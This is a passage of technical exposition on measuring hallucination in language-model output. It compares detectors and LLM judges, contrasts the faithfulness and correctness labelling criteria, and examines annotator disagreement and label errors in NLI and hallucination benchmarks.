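The sampling-based and internal-state detectors mentioned earlier look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the response. Li and colleagues compared 16 of these in OpenHalDet, published in June 2026. The errors occurred naturally, but the labels come from GPT-4o-mini rather than people, so a detector's correct answer counts as a mistake whenever GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong label.

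Li and colleagues ran the detectors on responses from four small open models. The best detector for each model had an ROC AUC between 70.3 and 83.7 on RAGTruth's prompts, and between 66.5 and 70.0 on summaries of BBC articles. The top scores on RAGTruth all came from detectors that use internal activations, which companies do not usually expose in their commercial models. Asking the model how confident it was gave an ROC AUC between 60.1 and 67.8 on RAGTruth. Sampling takes more compute because the model has to write each response several times, and Li and colleagues found that the extra compute did not reliably improve detection.

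These methods also have a basic weakness as tests of faithfulness. If a model learned about the museum's café in training, it may mention the café with high confidence in every sample even though the café isn't in the source, and nothing in the model's behaviour would suggest a problem.

Such methods scored higher than entailment in *HalluScan* (May 2026), but its results are better evidence about small models answering from memory than about checking a response against a source. It tested six detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the errors were natural. Asking a model to rate its own answer had an ROC AUC of 68.8, agreement between samples 63.8, NLI 58.4, and an LLM judge 51.0, which is about the same as guessing. Two of the three question sets come with no source document, so an NLI model has little to check an answer against. The judge had to run on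 a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, which is too small for judges like those in the other comparisons. The sets were also very uneven, with 93% of the answers wrong in one and 2.5% in another.

### Newer models, and what accuracy costs

GPT-4o and o3-mini are no longer good examples of what a judge can do. *FaithLens* compares its detector with several later models on 12 datasets. Eleven come from MiniCheck's benchmark and contain natural errors. The twelfth, HoVer, has claims that need several pieces of evidence, and its makers produced the false claims by altering true ones. The comparison uses versions of the datasets that another team had cleaned of ambiguous and mislabelled examples. The scores are macro-F1, so they cannot be compared with the balanced accuracies above.

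| Detector | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| o1 | 76.8 | $140.60 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

The largest MiniCheck scored 80.7, well above GPT-4o. FaithLens is only slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 overall, mainly because of its results on BBC summaries and meeting summaries. GPT-5.2 did better on seven datasets and FaithLens on four, with one tie. GPT-5.2 costs about 150 times as much to run. The ten cents for FaithLens covers renting a graphics processor at 80 cents an hour but not training. The saving would be negligible for a museum that checks a few dozen responses a day but significant for a company that checks millions.

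A newer type of detector, the *decision model*, has also made ready-made checks cheaper. It is a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. In October 2026, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general model from the GPT-6 family. The faithfulness test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 35% of which contained natural errors. The table shows results for gpt-6-sol and the two best decision models.

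| Detector | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |

The three detectors have almost the same balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in use. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 responses are unfaithful. At these error rates, gpt-6-sol would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 274 faithful responses, so only about one in seven of its warnings would be right. Perplexity Decider would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 30, so roughly half its warnings would be right. A hospital might accept gpt-6-sol's false alarms to avoid missing errors, but a museum's help desk would probably switch the detector off.

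Acting only on confident verdicts is a poor way to reduce false alarms from gpt-6-sol. Across the five types of error in the study, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. The other three decision models have a low cost, but they scored only 75.8%, 68.2% and 64.0% on the same responses.

Liu and colleagues got their best result by using the strongest decision model for most cases and a second model for the cases where the first was least confident. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, significantly above gpt-6-sol, at about 1% to 3% of its cost. They chose how many cases to send to the second model using the same responses they tested on, but choosing the number on separate responses lowered balanced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the best model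 alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

The wording of the question affects how well decision models perform too. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), Jev's ROC AUC on RAGTruth rose from 78.8 with a general question to 88.0 with one about faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried only one wording per task, so better instructions might also have reduced gpt-6-sol's false alarms.

The responses in RAGTruth come from older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model), and today's models may make fewer and subtler mistakes. FaithBench used somewhat newer models, and detectors did much worse on it, though it selected hard cases. A balanced accuracy of 83% or 85% on RAGTruth is therefore good evidence of how well a 2026 detector catches errors made by 2023 models, but weaker evidence of how well it would catch errors made by current ones.

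## Is an unsupported statement a false one?

When a detector flags the claim that the museum has a café, it shows only that the source doesn't mention one. The museum may still have a café, and a visitor who knew that would not call the response a hallucination. Researchers use "hallucination" for both unsupported claims and false ones, and often give both the same yes-or-no label.

Valjakka and colleagues give each meaning its own formula. Let a be an answer and R the reference, which is the text that serves as the source. A value of 1 marks a hallucination, and 0 marks its absence:

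y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim c for which R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ not-c, or which is specific and false

Under the faithfulness criterion (y_faith), any claim that the reference does not support (⊭) makes the answer a hallucination. Under the correctness criterion (y_fact), a claim makes the answer a hallucination only if the reference contradicts it or it gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or number that someone could look up.

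Valjakka and colleagues compare the criteria on four kinds of answer. Here they are for the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference:

| Kind of answer | Example | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone | Paris | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong answer | Lyon | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Right answer with a false addition | Paris, founded in 1887 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
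| Right answer with a true addition | Paris, which lies on the Seine | Hallucination | Pass |

The criteria disagree only about true information that a response adds to its source. How much this matters depends on how often models add such information and how the labeller treats it.

### 900 answers under two criteria

The choice of criterion has a large effect on benchmarks built from lists of questions with short reference answers. A model answers each question, and a program labels the answer by comparing it with the reference. Researchers use these labels to score hallucination detectors, including detectors that never see the reference. If the program counts every true detail missing from the reference as a hallucination, a detector loses points for accepting correct answers.

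Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the correctness criterion, consulting outside sources when the reference didn't settle a claim, and found hallucinations in 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them.

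They then tried several automatic labellers. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters took the reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis, with a cut-off of 0.5. It flagged as hallucinations 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator passed, and it missed 6 hallucinations. Between 98.3% and 99.4% of its errors were false alarms, depending on which model wrote the answers.

Part of this failure arises because the premise contains only the reference answer and leaves out the question. One question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". Llama-style answers to such questions are full sentences, in this case that the river flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". "Melbourne" alone doesn't entail even the first half of that sentence, so the result probably overstates how many false alarms come from true additions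 alone.

The seven LLM judges did see the question, so they give a better test. Valjakka and colleagues gave each judge two sets of instructions. The faithfulness instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and they ruled out outside knowledge. The correctness instructions explained that a claim isn't a hallucination just because it doesn't appear in the reference, and had the judge answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

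The measure of agreement with the annotator was *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which judge and annotator agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports a hallucination. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.808 between the two human annotators.

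GPT-5.4's verdicts on Llama's 300 answers illustrate the calculation. With the faithfulness instructions, it raised 110 false alarms and missed one hallucination, so it agreed with the annotator on 189 answers (63.0%). It flagged 81.0% of the answers and the annotator flagged 44.7%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.810 × 0.447 + 0.190 × 0.553 = 0.467. Kappa is then (0.630 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.306. With the correctness instructions, GPT-5.4 raised 20 false alarms and missed 13 hallucinations, so agreement rose to 89.0% and kappa to 0.779.

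In the table, each cell gives kappa with the faithfulness instructions and then with the correctness instructions.

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
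| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Changing the criterion helped every judge except Llama-3-8B, which got worse on two of the three sets. With the correctness instructions, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the annotator under both sets of instructions, while GPT-5.4, under the faithfulness instructions, flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. But the annotator was judging correctness, while the faithfulness instructions told the judges to flag anything the reference lacked. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed those instructions, whereas Opus seems to have left many true additions unflagged. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two models differ. Opus's leniency is convenient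 for a benchmark of correctness, but a museum that wants to catch every unsupported claim might prefer GPT-5.4.

### Ruling out other explanations

The two sets of instructions also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini. They wrote a step-by-step version of the faithfulness instructions and a short version of the correctness instructions, then tested all four versions on the 900 answers. Kappa came out as follows:

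| Criterion | Short instructions | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Switching from the faithfulness criterion to the correctness criterion raised agreement (kappa) by 0.305 with short instructions and by 0.434 with step-by-step instructions. Adding steps made little difference under the correctness criterion but lowered agreement under the faithfulness criterion, perhaps because they led the judge to apply that stricter criterion more thoroughly.

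Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether the additions were causing the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and used GPT-5.6 Sol to delete everything except the part that answered the question. After a human check, they kept 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average answer shrank from 48.4 words to 15.6, and GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate under the faithfulness instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but 32 of the shortened answers still failed.

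These results apply most directly to benchmarks with very short references. A news article supports far more of what a model might write about it than a one-word reference such as "Melbourne" does, so true additions should cause fewer false alarms there. The answering models were small, and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at the length limit. Judges agreed with the annotator less often on those answers. The main results also depend on one annotator's labels, and nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the study can't show how well any judge measures it.

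### The case for counting only the source

*TRUE* argues that truth about the world is subjective, which is more convincing for disputed claims than for opening dates. Two people who disagree about whether a policy worked can still agree on whether a report states that it did.

Rashkin and colleagues build a full evaluation method on this idea, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence passes if it meets all of these conditions:

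- The system supplies particular passages P along with the sentence.
- The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
- Once a reader has filled in what the context supplies, the sentence is a statement that makes sense alone at a given time.
- An ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P" the statement holds.

The truth of a sentence can depend on when it is said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was true in 2021 but not in 2010. Annotators first read the response without the source, because the source can help them guess what an unclear sentence meant. They then compare the response with the source and make no assumptions beyond the text. A response fails if it changes even a small detail, or if it misrepresents the source by leaving out important context.

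Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true, leaving that to a separate measure of the source's quality. The best argument for the strict view is that these two checks combine. If everything in the source is true and the source entails a claim, the claim is also true (or very probably true, under the looser definition of entailment that NLI uses). The museum can check its help pages once, then use an entailment test to check each response based on them.

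A judge that accepts unsupported statements when they are true gives weaker assurance, because it must determine which ones are true and may have learned the same mistakes as the model that wrote the response. Many facts also appear only in the source. If a summary of a patient's notes adds a dose that the notes don't contain, no encyclopedia can confirm it, and the safest policy is to flag it.

### The case for allowing true additions

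The strict view also flags information that readers want. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a BBC article that refers to "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither his first name nor his title, but both are correct and help a reader who doesn't know him.

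Such additions were common. Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 entities, such as names, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries of BBC articles written by the model BART. They looked up each entity that the article didn't support. Leaving aside 55 that misused material from the article, 441 of the unsupported entities were correct and 421 were not. The true share of correct entities may be a little higher, because they counted an entity as incorrect if they found nothing about it online. BART is an old model trained on summaries full of such additions, but in its output an unsupported statement was about as likely to be true as false.

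Maynez and colleagues argued in 2020 that additions are acceptable if they improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge, but they noted that researchers had reached no consensus on this. The benchmark *FaithBench* (2024) has a "benign" label for unsupported content that readers would accept or welcome.

Cao and colleagues tried to recognise the true additions without a search. One model estimated the probability of an entity from the rest of the summary alone, and another estimated it from the summary and the article together. If the article barely changed the probability, they took this as a sign of an error. A simple classifier used both probabilities, along with whether the entity appeared in the article, to predict whether the entity was correct. It was right 91.0% of the time, but accepting every entity would have been right about 85% of the time.

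### A separate label for outside knowledge

Instead of choosing between the strict and the tolerant view, a benchmark can give statements that depend on outside knowledge their own label. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, do this in a dataset called VeriGray. Let D be the document, E the body of knowledge about the world outside it, and s a sentence from a summary. The sentence is *out-dependent* if

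D ⊭ s and (D ∪ E) ⊨ s

A document may support a sentence only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, an article reports that in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and that he had earned six of them by 1986. The summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. To accept this, a reader must know that Masters winners receive a green jacket.

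Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They had to cite a reliable web page for each out-dependent sentence. The table gives the main labels and their shares.

| Label | Relation between document and sentence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document states it, perhaps in other words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The document implies it without stating it | 13% |
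| Out-dependent | The document implies it only with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, and the document doesn't contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies the opposite | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence get different labels | Under 1% |

Another label covers sentences that contain no facts. About two in five of the sentences that the document neither supported nor contradicted were out-dependent. This share is slightly lower than Cao and colleagues' figure for BART, but it counts whole sentences instead of names and numbers.

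Ding and colleagues count only fabricated and contradicting sentences as unfaithful. By that measure, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B. However, another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share of any model. Counting those as unfaithful too would more than triple GPT-5's rate, to about 22%. Neither figure is typical of GPT-5's summaries in general, because the documents came from *FaithBench*, which selected difficult cases.

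The out-dependent label also groups together sentences that the strict view might treat differently. The rules of the early entailment challenges allowed background knowledge as long as it didn't entail the hypothesis without the text. A reader who knows what a green jacket means still needs the text to learn how many Nicklaus won, so the sentence about the Masters could count as entailed. Juncker's title could not, because anyone who knows it can supply it without reading the article.

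When the general models had to choose among all the labels, they missed most of the out-dependent sentences, usually labelling them as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that these models may use knowledge from their training without identifying it as outside knowledge. The main comparison excluded out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, along with those that contained no facts. In that comparison, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% as a judge, compared with 60.8% for the largest MiniCheck. Letting GPT-5 search the web pages that the annotators had saved raised its score only to 83.6%.

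GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake on the short quiz references, flagging almost everything. A likely reason is that an addition stands out against a one-word reference, while a sentence that needs one outside fact can look like a paraphrase of a long article. Putting the right definition in a judge's instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will enforce strict faithfulness.

### When the source is wrong

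Sources do contain mistakes, although Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. Suppose again that the museum opened in 1913 and the source misprints the year as 1931. A response that gives 1931 passes the faithfulness criterion but fails the correctness criterion, because the date is false. A response that gives 1913 fails both criteria. It fails the correctness criterion even though it is true, because Valjakka and colleagues' formula also fails any claim that the reference contradicts. Their formula measures truth only if the reference is correct, which is a fair assumption for quiz answers but a risky one for web pages.

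Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, avoid this problem by giving every sentence two labels. Their 93,322 sentences come from answers to questions people typed into Tencent's search engine. One annotator decided whether the retrieved documents supported a sentence. Another, who could search the web, then decided whether it was true. A sentence can therefore be faithful but incorrect, for example when its source is out of date, or unfaithful but correct, for example when its source is misleading.

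Ma and colleagues' main example is less clear than these labels. A document lists 1949 as the publication year of the novel *1984*, and a model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, although he wrote it in 1948. They attribute the error to the model's reliance on a correct but misleading source. But a publication date doesn't entail a date of writing, so a careful faithfulness check should have caught this error too.

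They also argue that training models only to be faithful makes them depend too heavily on their documents. Their main experiments don't test this directly, because they don't include a model trained that way. But they show that a faithfulness check can help a judge assess truth. A judge trained only on correctness labels had an F1 of 31.9 out of 100 for finding incorrect sentences. Training it to assess faithfulness first, and then to reason from that to correctness, raised the score to 33.8, and further training with reinforcement learning raised it to 34.5. The gains are small and the scores are low, partly because only about one test sentence in eight was incorrect. These results also support the strict view's claim that truth is hard to check, even for a judge that has the documents.

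When a response is based on web searches, checking whether its sources are reliable is separate from checking whether they support its claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the summaries that Google shows with its search results, treats source quality and claim fidelity as two research questions. A high faithfulness score shows only that the claims match their source pages, not that those pages are reliable.

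## Why do careful annotators disagree on the label?

Suppose a museum's page includes the sentence "It is closed on Mondays," and a model responds, "The museum is open six days a week." Many readers would accept this response, because a page that mentions only a Monday closure suggests that the museum opens on the other days. A stricter reader would object that the museum might close on Sundays too. Neither has misread the page, but a test set needs a single label for the response, and researchers score detectors against it.

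### Split judgements on sentence pairs

This kind of disagreement already existed in NLI. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether it was just noise. They took 100 short sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable workers and a few pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

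Careful annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the same words differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreements were only accidental errors, in which case the judgements for each pair should cluster around a single point. They fitted two statistical models to each pair's judgements, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and compared how well the models predicted ten judgements they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. But 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and the extra curves usually predicted the held-back judgements at least as well. Carelessness would not produce the same second cluster in new judgements. In one example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

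More context did not increase agreement in a smaller experiment, where workers compared two words, then two sentences containing those words, then a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their judgements rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Fatigue may explain part of the rise, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory. Still, it gives no reason to expect more agreement when annotators compare a response with a long source.

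Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 annotations per pair, using the usual three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Nie and colleagues first required workers to pass a test on easy pairs, then hid more easy pairs among the real ones and blocked anyone who got too many of the hidden pairs wrong.

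The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of these changes look like corrections. The original majority had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. Other pairs stayed split. When the premise described a person gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis was that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", 50 workers chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

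A separate group of workers then gave 100 more labels to each of 200 pairs from both sets. The two groups' labels were divided in very similar proportions, but the majority label still differed for 6% of the SNLI pairs and 14% of the MultiNLI pairs. When annotators are almost equally divided, 100 of them may not be enough to establish which label is more common.

Some splits don't matter for detecting hallucination. In another pair, 56 workers chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral, but a yes-or-no detector counts both labels as unsupported. The split over the parachute does matter, because half the workers would pass the sentence and half would flag it.

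The definition of entailment doesn't settle such cases. The organisers of the 2005 challenge defined it by what people would typically infer, which gives a clear answer when 95 readers out of 100 draw the inference but not when 50 do. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early dispute in which Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated what a sentence entails from what it suggests. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice. "Open six days a week" would probably fail under Zaenen's approach, while under Manning's it depends on how many readers accept it. Researchers never formally agreed, but the large datasets mostly followed Manning.

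Nie and colleagues found that the accuracy of NLI models fell from about 90% on the pairs annotators agreed on most to about 50% on the pairs they agreed on least. They tested models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Newer models may do better, but no model can reliably predict which label will win a close vote. The models' probabilities also didn't match how annotators were divided, so an entailment probability of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of readers would accept the claim.

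### Mistakes and genuine disagreement

Some disagreements are mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate these from real differences in judgment. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who wrote it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

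In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three labels. On review, the one who chose entailment and the one who chose contradiction both rejected their own explanations. That left neutral, which makes sense because the premise gives only the low end of the price range.

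The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and the review found that 129 of them were errors. Removing these lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained. Ordinary NLI data would have less disagreement, since these pairs came from a set chosen for it.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works for any number of annotators. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

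α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of responses. If they call half the responses faithful overall, chance would produce disagreement on about 50%, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If they call 90% faithful, chance disagreement is only about 18%, and alpha falls to about 0.44. Social scientists commonly look for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

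In *VariErr NLI*, alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after annotators rejected some of their own labels. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted its explanation. Part of that last increase is automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject raises agreement.

### FaithBench and its borderline labels

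*FaithBench* shows the same problem in summaries by language models. It started from Vectara's leaderboard data and ran five detectors (HHEM, TrueTeacher, the large NLI model from *TRUE*, and two GPT judges) on summaries by ten models. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. *FaithBench* kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed passages that contradicted themselves, contained stray captions or advertisements, or required knowledge of European sports. The first release had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

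Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, labelled the summaries, with at least two annotators for each. They marked every doubtful piece of text and gave it one of the last three labels below. A summary with nothing marked counted as consistent.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Nothing to mark | |
| Benign | Unsupported, but acceptable because of common knowledge or reasoning | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" |
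| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is a hallucination | A train 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign | "Penguins cannot fly" becomes "No birds can fly" |

Each annotator's label for a whole summary was the worst label they gave any part of it, on a ranking from consistent (best) to unwanted (worst). Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.748 for the two clear classes, consistent and unwanted, which is below the usual standard of 0.8. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries also formed a third class.

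Agreement would have been lower without discussion. The annotators first worked alone, and alpha in that round was as low as 0. They then discussed their differences but could keep any label they were confident in. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also give a group shared habits that a new annotator wouldn't have.

The published examples suggest that benign and unwanted were hard to tell apart. One passage names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the annotators labelled the word "film" benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020. A summary called them cases of "the disease", and the annotators labelled that unwanted. Most readers would probably find both inferences equally easy.

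Whether a benchmark counts the middle labels as hallucination can change its results considerably. If only unwanted content counts, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries and 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contain hallucinations. Counting questionable and benign content as well raises these rates to 66% and 84%, and Claude drops from fourth place among the ten models to joint seventh. These rates don't describe the models' ordinary output, because the benchmark uses summaries chosen for being hard to judge.

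### Wrong and ambiguous labels in 14 benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for both mistakes and ambiguity in a broader sample. It had 1,749 claims, with their documents, from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in MiniCheck's benchmark.

Reading every document would have taken too long, so language models were used to find suspicious labels. Four models judged each claim and gave their reasons. If at least one disagreed with the human label, another model checked whether the reasoning behind the disagreement was complete, logical and faithful to the document. Human reviewers received only the 344 claims for which that reasoning passed all three checks.

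Two of the paper's authors then reviewed each claim, taking about four minutes on average, and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the case was debatable. If neither found the case debatable, they treated the original label as a mistake when both accepted the reasoning, and counted a model error when both rejected it. They rechecked some disagreements for slips of their own, then classed the remaining cases as ambiguous. They found 117 mislabelled claims (6.7% of the sample), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors.

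Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims by their main cause. Another 2.5% did not fit any of the four kinds in the table.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Gives the name as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says of an offensive tweet that "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologises |
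| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists a language's consonants in phonetic symbols | One of the consonants is the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds | It is "around 198 pounds" |

Some of these examples are more ambiguous than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether the company's statement is an apology, and a closer reading won't settle it. Hardly anyone would dispute that 197.9 is around 198. The photographer's first name is the same kind of case as Joe Biden's, which *FaithBench* calls benign, and VeriGray has a separate label for statements that need outside knowledge. A rule about outside knowledge could settle some of these cases, though benchmarks might choose different rules.

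The counts are lower bounds for the sample, because nobody reviewed the other 1,405 claims. A wrong label stayed in the data if all four models agreed with it. An ambiguous claim went unnoticed if the models happened to choose the same label as the original annotator.

The original benchmarks probably contain more ambiguity than the sample. Before drawing it, Seo and colleagues had a language model read each claim without its document and discard those too vague or subjective to verify, about 42% of the total. Not all of these would be ambiguous to someone with the document. For example, "Employees have 52 days to accept" might be clear in context. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks.

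They then corrected the wrong labels, set the ambiguous claims aside, and compared detectors on the data before and after these changes. The table shows macro-F1 for the five detectors that scored highest on the original data. R1-Qwen and R1-Llama are open models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
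| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (largest) | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen (32 billion) | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama (70 billion) | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

Every score rose, but MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels can distort rankings. That seems right, though their method may also have favoured the general models. They reviewed a label only if a general language model had disagreed with it, so wrong labels that counted only against MiniCheck stayed in the data. They excluded the four screening models from the ranking, but o1 and Claude probably have more in common with those four than MiniCheck does. MiniCheck also did much worse than the larger models on claims that need several steps of reasoning, so part of the gap is probably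 real.

The same selection probably explains the extremely low scores on ambiguous claims, such as o1's 9.4, which is far worse than guessing. A claim could enter this set only if a language model had disagreed with its original label, and similar models would be expected to disagree with many of the same labels. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear claims but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, which is a more useful sign of ambiguity than the low scores.

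Adding nine worked examples to the judge's instructions improved almost every general model's score on the clear claims. GPT-4o's score rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1's rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. With four other sets of nine examples, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because it is hard to describe every borderline case in general instructions.

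However, the wording of the instructions also changed. In the version without examples, the judge had to decide whether the document strongly implied the claim, while in the version with examples it had to fail a claim if any information was missing from the document. This stricter rule could account for some of the improvement. It may also help explain why o1 passed about 86% of the ambiguous claims without examples and only about 60% with them.

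### What ambiguity does to a score

An annotator who mislabels an example because they overlooked a sentence will usually change the label once someone points it out. Many of the mislabelled examples that *TRUE*'s reviewers found were presumably mistakes of this kind. When the label is ambiguous, checking it again only adds another opinion. Collecting 100 opinions gives a better estimate of how people divide, but it doesn't make either label right.

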